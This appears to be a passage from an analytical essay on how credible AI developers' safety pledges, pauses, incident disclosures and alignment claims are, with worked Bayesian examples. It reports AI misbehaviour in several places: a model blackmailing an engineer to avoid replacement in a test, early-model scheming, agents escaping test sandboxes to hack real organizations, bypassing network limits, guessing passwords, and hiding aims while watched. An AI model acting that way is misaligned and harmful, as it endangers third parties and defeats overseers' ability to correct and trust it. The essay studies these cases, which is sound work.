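|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Both |
| $10 million | $1 million | $6 million | Both |
| $50 million | $5 million | $30 million | Only the safe developer |
| $150 million | $15 million | $90 million | Neither |

The unsafe developer doesn't make the pledge if 0.6F is more than $10 million, so F has to be above about $17 million. The safe developer makes the pledge if 0.1F is less than $10 million, so F has to be below $100 million. If F is between those figures, only the safe developer makes the pledge, so the pledge reveals which developer is safe.

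A large penalty for breaking a pledge isn't enough to show that a developer is safer if the pledge forbids something of little value. A developer can always keep its pledge and lose only what it would have gained by breaking it. If that gain is $12 million, keeping the pledge costs an unsafe developer $7.2 million on average (0.6 × 12). It still benefits from making the pledge, however large the penalty.

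Even if both developers make the pledge and there is no penalty for breaking it, outsiders can learn something later from whether each developer keeps it. If they initially see a 50 percent chance that a developer is safe, they should lower this to 14 percent if it breaks the pledge and raise it to 69 percent if it keeps it. But the hospital may already have bought the model by then.

Amending a pledge costs a developer less than breaking it. Suppose breaking the pledge would cost $50 million in lost business, but rewriting it first would cost only $5 million. An unsafe developer that wants to break the pledge will rewrite it instead. Its average cost of pledging therefore falls from $30 million to $3 million, and safe and unsafe developers both make the pledge again.

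### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Developers can amend their pledges over time, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) quotes the first version alongside later ones. In the first, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to apply the matching safety procedures. In version 2.0, of October 2024, it instead promised to "act promptly" to reduce the risk until the required safeguards were in place. In version 2.2, it still promised to pause training in some cases if security wasn't good enough.

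Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that promise. Anthropic now says it will delay development as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. In announcing the change, it said it wanted commitments that were difficult but achievable for one company acting alone. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing.

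The old pledge may have been a weaker signal than it appeared. In an online discussion, Mahajan recalled learning from a report how hard it would be to reach one of the higher security levels, and thought that was when people should have stopped trusting the policy to hold. Another participant agreed that Anthropic would clearly have had to change it substantially. In the example, if even a safe developer has a 90 percent chance of wanting to break a pledge and an unsafe one is certain to want to, the pledge distinguishes them only if the penalty for breaking it is between $10 million and about $11 million.

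The new pledge is easier to keep and therefore less informative. A developer with a comfortable lead gives up relatively little by pausing, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it has such a lead. A similar exception lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them. With enough exceptions like these, one careless developer could free all the others from their promises.

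### Changes that developers don't mention

Anthropic at least announced that it had given up the pause. Customers can't penalize a change they don't notice. Zhu measured how often developers tell readers what they have changed, using the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks for managing catastrophic risk and tracing 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope or threshold, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

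Eight of the revisions came with a published account of what had changed. Those revisions made 392 material changes, and the accounts failed to identify 252 of them, or 64 percent. For 134 of the 252, the account mentioned the general kind of commitment but left readers to find the change. The other 118 weren't mentioned at all. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

| Revision | Material changes | Not identified | Not mentioned at all | Existing commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere, as a share of those changed |
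|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

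Across all twelve revisions, 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another, but the share is still 70 percent without those cases.

In their accounts, developers failed to identify 70 percent of these weakenings and 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. They left out 33 percent of the weakenings and 30 percent of the improvements entirely, so they mentioned weakenings almost as often as improvements but described them more vaguely. Google DeepMind, for example, said it had sharpened its danger thresholds in a revision that removed a number from one of them. Its earlier threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, while the later one referred only to "historical rates." Meta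 was more direct, stating in its list of changes that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

Anthropic has published comparisons marking every edit in five revisions, but none for version 3.0, the largest revision. When it announced that version, Anthropic discussed the loosened commitments at length but didn't list them all. For instance, it didn't mention dropping a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

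In the pledge example, suppose a developer loses $50 million when customers notice that it has weakened its pledge. If customers notice only the 30 percent of weakenings that the accounts identify, the average penalty is $15 million, slightly too little to deter an unsafe developer from making the pledge. If a vague mention is enough to alert customers, they notice 67 percent, and the average penalty rises to about $34 million, which deters an unsafe developer but not a safe one. The real chance that customers notice differs from both figures because journalists and rivals also compare the texts.

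Zhu's counts depend on many close judgments. AI models assisted with the first round of coding and did all the reliability checks, so no other person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account had identified a change or only hinted at it. Zhu also had no figures from other industries for comparison. Zhu doesn't claim that developers meant to hide anything, and the people who write a list of changes may simply be keener to describe what they have added.

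California requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but a developer can explain the purpose of a revision without listing every change. Developers left 60 percent of changes unidentified in the three revisions before the law took effect in January 2026, and 67 percent in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law by. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

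### Promises too vague to break

Even a pledge that nobody amends must be specific enough for outsiders to tell when a developer has broken it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the field's youth can't fully explain the low scores.

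Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A developer that has promised only to consider a pause can keep training without breaking its promise. It often wasn't clear who had the final say on these steps, and all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies on their written commitments, not on whether they kept them, and the scores predate Anthropic's version 3.0. Anthropic, which had scored highest, then made 56 of the changes that Zhu counted as weakening. A purchasing officer who relied on the old score would have credited Anthropic with promises it had since withdrawn.

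California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what legally counts as a violation. Even if every violation drew the maximum fine, the unsafe developer in the example would pay only $600,000 on average, while the pledge is worth $10 million to it. An effective deterrent therefore has to come from customers, investors, staff or other laws.

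The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, though Donald Trump called it "morally binding," according to NDTV Profit. Executives of all six companies could sign it whether or not they meant to comply, so outsiders can't tell from the signatures which company is safer. Each company's next actions may be more informative. OpenAI has at least linked its embedded evaluators to the accord.

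A promise to act if everyone else does can commit a developer to just as little. In June Anthropic called for the industry to have an option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. A careful developer that wants a pause might support that, but so might a careless one that expects its rivals to refuse.

### A model kept from the public

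A developer that holds back a finished model gives up sales immediately. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't intend to release to the public because it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous. It instead gave access to selected technology companies so they could strengthen their defenses before others had similar tools.

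Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which was significantly more capable than its previous public models, on 9 June. The company had therefore gone about nine weeks without selling such abilities to the general public, though it may have earned something from its partners during that time. The partners were also good publicity. Transformer reported that Altman regarded the restriction as fear-based marketing.

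Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* suggests two commercial reasons for caution. Developers of free models, mostly in China, train cheaper models on a leading model's answers once it is public, so a narrow release gives them less to copy. The industry was also short of computing power, so Anthropic might have struggled to serve a demanding new model to everyone. Legal risk would have been another reason, since victims of a hacking campaign might have sued Anthropic if its model had made the campaign possible.

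Publicity alone is a weak explanation for Anthropic's limited release, because governments also took the model's hacking abilities seriously. But the restriction doesn't clearly set Anthropic apart from its rivals. Within about a week, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber under similar limits, though Zvi Mowshowitz described that model as less capable in *AI #164*. If OpenAI could copy the restriction that quickly, it may not have been much of a sacrifice, or both companies may have had good reason to be careful.

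The US government barred foreign nationals from using two newer, related models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after Fable 5 came out. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Simula, so the company shut both models down for everyone in June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that the government let a group of trusted American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, and that Fable 5 was back on public sale worldwide by 1 July. Security fears kept customers from using a model in June, as they had in April, but the June shutdown is no evidence that Anthropic was careful, because a careless developer would have had to obey the order too.

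### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later, so the pause can't have delayed that launch by much. Hugging Face had made the attack public in July, and by August OpenAI faced questions from customers and the risk of lawsuits, so a careless company might well have paused too.

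In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that had got around a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. The first account, if right, is better evidence of care, because OpenAI stopped expensive work over an incident that had done little visible harm. Legal exposure is again a likely motive if the second is right. Either way, the main cost was the delay to future models, which outsiders can't easily estimate.

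OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks. OpenAI lost only the revenue that GPT-6.1 would have added to sales of GPT-6, which had been on the market for less than a month. The model was arguably also not ready to sell, because a hospital, for example, doesn't want an agent that edits records it was only asked to read. This makes it hard to separate the safety reason for shelving the model from the commercial one.

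Publicity is a less likely motive for shelving the model, since the news came from a Wall Street Journal report. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* points out that not all signals are intentional. An unintentional signal can be more convincing because a company has little reason to stage something it doesn't expect outsiders to see, but this argument fails if OpenAI arranged the leak.

### A careful developer or a dangerous model?

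A pause can be evidence both that a developer is careful and that its model is dangerous. Suppose half of developers are careful, and one in five models is dangerous whether or not its developer is careful. A careful developer pauses 90 percent of the time if its model is dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. A careless one pauses 30 percent of the time if its model is dangerous and never if it isn't. By Bayes's rule, a pause raises the chance that the developer is careful from 50 to 81 percent, and the chance that the model is dangerous from 20 to 75 percent. The pause might encourage a hospital choosing a long-term supplier, but a hospital about to install that model should wait.

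Choi and colleagues assume that competing models carry similar risks because developers build them in similar ways. If so, a pause at OpenAI also gives customers of companies that haven't paused reason to worry about those companies' models.

A pause reveals less about the developer once everyone knows the model is dangerous. If a public incident would make careless developers pause 80 percent of the time, a pause raises the chance that the developer is careful from 50 to only 53 percent. If the developer carries on, that chance falls to 33 percent. This fits Rosenstock's observation that the same signal can mean different things in different contexts. Rosenstock also warns that signals change their meaning as people respond to incentives. If pauses start to win customers, careless developers will announce more of them, perhaps when they are already short of computing power.

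A pause that begins before anyone outside the company knows about a problem is better evidence of care than one that follows press coverage. It also helps to know what the developer stopped, since a company can withhold a model from customers while its own staff continue to use it.

The company's records could help show why it paused. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR at least eight weeks to investigate its cybersecurity incidents. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. An investigator with similar access to a developer's decision to pause could find out whether the safety team asked for the pause before the lawyers or the sales team did, and whether the model was otherwise ready to sell.

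The developer could also say at the start of a pause what would have to change before it resumed training. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but outsiders can't check its confidence. They could check a promise not to resume until an evaluator had tried a set number of times to get an agent past the new network controls and failed every time. A developer with a dangerous model and no fix would risk months without training if it made that promise.

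## Does publishing unflattering findings make a developer more credible?

A developer that publishes a bad result it could have kept quiet risks embarrassment, lost customers and questions from legislators, whereas one that pauses gives up time or revenue. Anthropic published such results in May 2025, when it reported that a new model had attempted blackmail in a test, and in July 2026, when it reported that its models had broken into three organizations' systems.

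Outsiders may learn from an unflattering report whether the developer is candid (willing to publish results that hurt it), how hard it looks for problems, and how safe its model is. The report can raise their opinion of the developer's candor and effort while lowering their opinion of the model's safety.

Suppose a hospital's purchasing officer thinks a developer is equally likely to be candid or concealing. A candid developer publishes a bad test result with probability 0.8, and a concealing one with probability 0.1. If the officer sees a bad result, her belief that the developer is candid rises, by Bayes's rule, from 50 percent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89 percent. Suppose also that half of models are safe, whichever kind of developer made them, and that 20 percent of safe models and 60 percent of unsafe ones do badly on the test. The same result then lowers her belief that the model is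 safe from 50 to 25 percent.

| What the officer believes | If she sees a bad result | If she sees none |
|---|---|---|
| The developer is candid | 89% | 41% |
| The model is safe | 25% | 55% |

Publishing lowers the officer's confidence in this model by 30 points, but it gives the developer a reputation that helps it sell the next one. If the next model has no bad result to report, the officer will think there is about a 60 percent chance that it is safe, compared with about 55 percent if the developer had hidden the earlier result. At that rate, the developer would need five or six clean launches to make up for the loss. A developer that cared only about sales to this hospital would probably hide the result.

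Publishing a serious flaw can also be evidence that a developer tests thoroughly, since a developer that reports no flaws may not have looked for any. Suppose thorough testers find a serious flaw 60 percent of the time, cursory testers find one 15 percent of the time, and both publish what they find. A reader who initially sees a 50 percent chance that a developer tests thoroughly should raise that to 80 percent after it publishes a serious flaw.

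### How bad news builds a reputation

*Reputation management and the disclosure of earnings forecasts* (Beyer and Dye, 2012) analyzes a similar trade-off for company managers. A forthcoming manager discloses every earnings forecast he receives. A strategic manager discloses a forecast only if it benefits him, considering both the share price and his reputation for being forthcoming. Beyer and Dye found that strategic managers can build that reputation by disclosing unfavorable forecasts, and that some value it enough to disclose even the worst ones.

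Kellogg Insight's *Managing Managers’ Reputations* (2013) describes a problem with the first version of Beyer and Dye's theory. They had expected strategic managers to withhold any news worse than some cutoff. Suppose strategic AI developers withheld every safety score below 40. Only a forthcoming developer would then publish a 39, so publishing one would prove that a developer was forthcoming. A strategic developer with a 39 would lose almost nothing by publishing it to get that reputation, so it would publish too, and the cutoff would no longer hold. Beyer and Dye solved the problem by assuming that the same manager is forthcoming in some periods and strategic in others, and that managers differ in how likely they are to be forthcoming.

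Publishing a bad result therefore can't be conclusive proof of candor, because developers that conceal bad results would copy any behavior that was conclusive. If they published half of their bad results to look candid, the officer's belief that the developer is candid would rise to 62 percent instead of 89.

The theory also implies that as managers care more about their reputations, those likely to be strategic in the future disclose more often now, while those likely to be forthcoming disclose less often. Frequent disclosure today may therefore come from someone who expects to need the reputation later. Kellogg Insight quotes Dye on Bernard Madoff, whose excellent reputation among investors helped his fraud grow. An AI developer could similarly publish a minor embarrassment this year and be believed next year when it leaves out something serious. The officer should give more credit for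 a finding that would have been damaging for a concealing developer to publish.

### The blackmail test

Publishing the blackmail finding was costly in this sense. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails it could read implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable, Claude threatened in 84 percent of trials to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

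The researchers designed the scenario so that Claude could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Anthropic concluded that the model showed concerning behavior in many respects but showed no coherent hidden goals, and that it posed no major new risk.

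The card contained an even more damaging passage, which attracted less notice. Apollo Research had tested an early version of the model and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice, explaining that the early version had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions, that it had since largely fixed this fault, and that the tests were somewhat artificial. But it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Anthropic said the final model behaved roughly like others already on the market, but it based this on similar tests of its own, and readers could not verify the claim.

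The press focused on the threats. Axios' headline, "Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail" (2025), did not mention that the scenario was invented, although the article did. Fortune (2025) also called the test fictional, but began its report by saying that the model often resorts to blackmail when someone threatens to replace it. A reader of this coverage could easily have concluded that Claude was more dangerous than its competitors.

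That conclusion would have required results for competitors' models. Anthropic soon ran such scenarios on other companies' models in its "Agentic Misalignment" project. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) summarized the results for OpenAI. GPT-4.1 behaved harmfully about as often as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, and GPT-4o did so about as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, or slightly less often. Both OpenAI models sometimes used blackmail, leaked confidential documents or took actions that denied emergency care to a dying adversary.

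OpenAI's reasoning models had lower blackmail rates, 9 percent for o3 and 1 percent for o4-mini, but the researchers had to modify the scenario for these two, so their rates aren't comparable with the others. The scenarios were also built around Claude's known faults, and models that didn't commit blackmail often misbehaved in some other way. Bowman and colleagues therefore treat the results as proof that all of these models will misbehave in such ways for some prompts, and do not use them to rank the models. The original finding had revealed a weakness of the whole industry, but the headlines were about the company that looked for it first.

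### Testing each other's models

The summary was part of an exchange in which each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They did the work in June and July 2025, and both published their findings on 27 August. Each relaxed some of its filters so the other could test the models themselves. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind and said it supported "accountable and transparent evaluation."

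Anthropic's half reported problems with both companies' models. Bowman and colleagues found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with clearly harmful requests, including improvised bombs, spyware and attacks on sporting events, often after just a simple, direct request. But they reported that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as Anthropic's own models or better. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, and Claude Opus 4 was one of the two models most prone to endorsing a user's apparent delusions.

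A company's admission that a rival's product is as good as its own is more credible than a boast, because the company gains nothing by inventing it. Criticism of a rival is harder to interpret. A company testing a rival's models may want to make the rival look bad, but if the rival is testing its models at the same time, it may also want to be lenient in the hope of the same treatment. Nobody outside the two companies could tell how much either motive mattered. Bowman and colleagues did disclose a bias against OpenAI. They had built their software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using its tools in about 6 percent of conversations.

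The exchange also hurt both companies less than it might have, because by the time the results came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4.1. Both said the newer models had improved on some of the faults. A developer risks fairly little by admitting the failings of a model it has already superseded. The purchasing officer would learn more about a developer's candor from the card for the model it is trying to sell her.

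### How the 2026 break-ins came out

In 2026 four developers had to decide what to say about break-ins by their own models. Apart from the attack on Hugging Face, the break-ins happened during hacking exercises run with Irregular, a company that tests models' cybersecurity skills. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but the test environment was accidentally connected to the internet.

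| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told the public | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face had reported the attack on 16 July |
| Anthropic, three organizations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Its own review, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI, one website | Date not given | Late July | 4 August | No press report is known to have come first |
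| Meta, one company | Date not given | Late July | 5 August | A press report the same day |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | 18 September | Questions from a newspaper |

Anthropic's disclosure is the clearest example of voluntary disclosure. Anthropic says it began its review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day and notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July. The two victims it had reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic could probably have told the victims privately and said nothing in public, as Google later did.

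The report also gave evidence of effort, because Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs to find six in which a model broke into a real system. But Anthropic began the search only after OpenAI's announcement, and it had missed the earliest incident for about three months. The findings about the models were mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, convinced itself otherwise, and released a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped on its own when it realized that the target was real.

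OpenAI's first disclosure was quicker but less voluntary. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI could expect investigators to trace the attack, so even a company that wanted to hide it might have disclosed it. Suppose announcing an incident costs a developer $20 million in lost business, and exposure by someone else costs it $50 million. The developer will announce the incident whenever the chance of exposure is above 40 percent, even if it places no value on candor.

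Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* emphasizes the gap between the attack and the admission. OpenAI's later technical report suggests that the company was unaware of the attack for most of that time. It detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection almost by chance, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and Hugging Face replied that it already had. If this account is right, the delay is evidence of poor monitoring but not much evidence about OpenAI's candor.

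Meta and Google were not the first to disclose. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta learned of its breach from Irregular. According to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, Meta confirmed the breach on the day The Information published the story and promised a full account once it had the facts. Hamit (2026) writes in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that OpenAI had announced its own Irregular incident the day before Meta's confirmation. Anthropic had disclosed Irregular's faulty setup by then, so OpenAI may have expected news of its own incident to get out.

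Google waited about seven weeks to disclose the incident publicly. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* says that Google informed the three companies and federal authorities but made nothing public until The Wall Street Journal asked. Google argued that it didn't need to disclose the incident because the model did no harm and stopped when it identified the systems as real. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) quotes a reply from Jack Cable, who runs the security startup Corridor. He objected that models were going out of bounds and carrying out real cyberattacks.

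Google's argument would justify a short announcement better than it justifies silence. Companies that run bug bounties invite attacks, and these three companies had not. If Gemini did stop each time, Google had a more favorable incident to report than Anthropic did with Opus 4.7. Its silence suggests that it expected any news of a break-in to hurt, however well the model had behaved. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) points out that Google was, for a time during this silence, one of the only developers that had not disclosed a lapse. Outsiders who took silence as a sign of bad news would have asked Google about it in August.

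OpenAI was slower with another set of incidents. Its agents probed US government websites over the summer, but the public did not hear about it until late September. The delay counts against OpenAI's candor only to the extent that the company knew earlier. About ten days before the public heard, OpenAI had published a framework for reporting incidents, along with six previously undisclosed examples of model misbehavior. If OpenAI follows the framework, outsiders will be able to compare when future incidents happen with when it reports them.

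### How complete was the confession?

A developer can admit an incident and still leave out the worst of it, just as a launch post can leave out unflattering scores. In July other AI executives pressed OpenAI to say more about the attack, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was continuing (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Their analysis therefore couldn't show whether OpenAI's agents had done similar things in other months.

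Readers could at least compare OpenAI's account with that of the victim, Hugging Face, and The Record found that the two differed. Hugging Face said the attackers first got in through a malicious dataset, while OpenAI's first account described stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The victims in Anthropic's incidents had noticed nothing, so the public had only Anthropic's account until an outside investigator could read the transcripts.

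That version was also more favorable to Anthropic than the bare facts. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, and listed differences from OpenAI's incidents, such as that its own models had used an open path to the internet while OpenAI's had broken out. The distinctions are real, and Anthropic admitted that the line between the two kinds of failure isn't sharp. But a disclosure that ends with a favorable comparison to a competitor does less harm to the developer's reputation than a plain one.

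### Is alarm a form of advertising?

Skeptics doubt that publishing alarming findings hurts a developer. In their view, a report that a model can hack or deceive shows customers and investors how powerful it is, and may lead governments to pass rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fearmongering. The following month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to alarm over Anthropic's report that hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign. He said people who wanted regulatory capture were using dubious studies to scare the public, so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. Sam Altman's remark about fear-based marketing, directed at the limited release of Mythos Preview, was a milder version of the same charge.

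These critics have their own interests, since Meta was known for releasing open models and Altman competes with Anthropic. But having a motive doesn't make a critic's criticism or a developer's finding wrong.

If the charge is right and bad results attract customers, developers that would otherwise conceal them will publish them too. If they did so 70 percent of the time, publication would raise the purchasing officer's estimate that the developer is candid from 50 percent to only 53 percent. An accurate bad result would still lower her estimate that the model is safe.

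Some disclosures fit the skeptics' reading better than others. In its first account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) said the incident involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and implied that abilities seen in tests also worked in the real world. It then invited defenders to apply for access to its models. A careful company might have written the same, because defenders need to know what they face, but the text also works as a sales pitch. Anthropic's July disclosure that Claude had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had found no complex vulnerabilities is poor advertising by comparison. In August, Anthropic told customers that its biological weapons filters had been off for eleven months, and a careless company would gain even less from disclosing that.

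The theory about burdening rivals has a similar weakness. After Sacks's attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the company had supported California's SB 53, which spares smaller developers. His point addresses the complaint about startups, but a law can still favor companies that already do most of what it requires.

Outsiders can settle part of the dispute by repeating the experiments. Anthropic released the materials for its blackmail scenarios, so a skeptic who thinks the result was staged can change the prompts and see whether the behavior disappears.

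### Why rivals may not believe a warning

Competitors have a particular reason to distrust a developer's unflattering findings, because the developer gains an advantage if it frightens them into slowing down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, analyzes two developers that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

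The paper concludes that developers may set such a high risk threshold for acting that even compelling warnings don't trigger joint action, because each fears falling behind. It also concludes that a developer that discloses selectively, to make a danger look worse, can undermine trust in all the evidence it and its rival share. A warning is most credible when the rival is already close to being able to verify it.

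Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a serious danger. An honest developer would issue a warning 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. A warning from a developer the rival trusts to be honest would raise the rival's estimate to 67 percent. But if the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the developer would issue a warning regardless of the evidence, the warning raises the rival's estimate to only 29 percent. If the rival then runs an equally good test of its own and also finds danger, its estimate rises to 77 percent.

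Events in July 2026 fit the point about verification. Anthropic had little need to trust OpenAI's announcement before acting on it, because Hugging Face had independently reported the attack and Anthropic could search its own records. The review also required a much smaller sacrifice than a pause in training.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives reason for pessimism about responses that require more sacrifice. In its analysis, a limited disaster, or "warning shot," does little to slow a winner-takes-all race unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for harm. Many people expect such a disaster to bring competitors together, but it may even speed up the race if a developer trusts itself more than its rival to build the technology safely.

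### Rewards and penalties

Developers have been visibly penalized for candor, sometimes with inaccurate headlines. Chan (2026) reported Anthropic's voluntary disclosure under the headline *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, although Anthropic had said that Claude made no deliberate attempt to escape. Google stayed silent and still got a similar headline in September, when the Tribune said Gemini broke out of its test environment. But Google's story came weeks after its rivals' and was less novel.

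Politicians have not clearly distinguished between developers that volunteered information and those that had little choice but to disclose it. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach, according to The Straits Times. When Anthropic reported incidents that the victims had missed, one response was a congressman's demand for its logs.

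Nobody seems to have measured whether a developer that publishes bad findings sells more or hires more easily afterward. Such a study would have to separate the effect of the disclosure from that of the incident, perhaps by comparing Anthropic and Google, whose models did similar things but whose disclosures differed.

*Capital Market Consequences of Managers' Voluntary Disclosure Styles*, a 2012 study, offers some indirect evidence from finance. It found that share prices react more strongly to a manager's forecast when the manager's earlier forecasts were accurate, and when investors are more uncertain. By analogy, customers might give more weight to a good safety result from a developer whose earlier reports had proved accurate, including any bad news. The analogy is limited because investors soon learn whether a forecast was right, while customers such as hospitals seldom get such feedback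 on a system card.

Penalties can also discourage candor. Rogers and Van Buskirk found in 2009 that companies voluntarily disclosed less after lawsuits over their disclosures. If AI developers react the same way, a government that treats a voluntarily reported incident as harshly as one uncovered by the press will receive fewer voluntary reports.

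## Why do claims about a model's goals carry so little information?

A claim about a model's goals predicts what the model would do in situations nobody has tested, whereas an incident report describes something it did. A developer that calls its model *aligned* is predicting that the model would still pursue the aims the developer intended if it ran a hospital's computers overnight with nobody reading the logs, or found a way to copy itself to a server outside the developer's control. The second situation matters more because the developer might never be able to correct the model afterward.

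Developers make claims about their models' goals. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe Claude Opus 4.6 had "dangerous coherent goals that would raise the risk of sabotage." Anthropic went further in its April report on Mythos Preview, concluding that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk" (as quoted by Redwood Research).

Most of the evidence for these claims is good behavior in tests, but a model that behaves well in tests may not behave well elsewhere. It might have a hidden aim and behave well only when observed, because it expects its developer to retrain it if anyone notices the aim. Or it might have no hidden aim but have learned in training to do whatever scores well in situations that look like tests. Either model could get the same test results as an aligned one.

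Even when a model misbehaves, its reasons may be unclear. When a model helps with something harmful, Anthropic's alignment researchers want to know whether it recognized the harm. During internal use, an early version of Claude Opus 5 accidentally lost its login to a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic attributed such behavior to the model's eagerness to finish the user's task, not to any goal of its own. That is the simplest explanation, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account.

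### Why both kinds of developer say it

Suppose the hospital's purchasing officer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a developer's model is aligned. The developer knows whether it is. The developer gives up nothing by saying "our model is aligned", wins the sale if she believes it, and can't be proved wrong.

Suppose a listener thinks a developer's model is 70 percent likely to be aligned, and the developer says that it is. If only developers with aligned models said this, she would believe it, so a developer with a misaligned model would say it too. Because both would say it, her estimate stays at 70 percent. Stronger wording doesn't help, because a developer with a misaligned model can copy any wording that would persuade her.

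In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. They found that the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, and that the message can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

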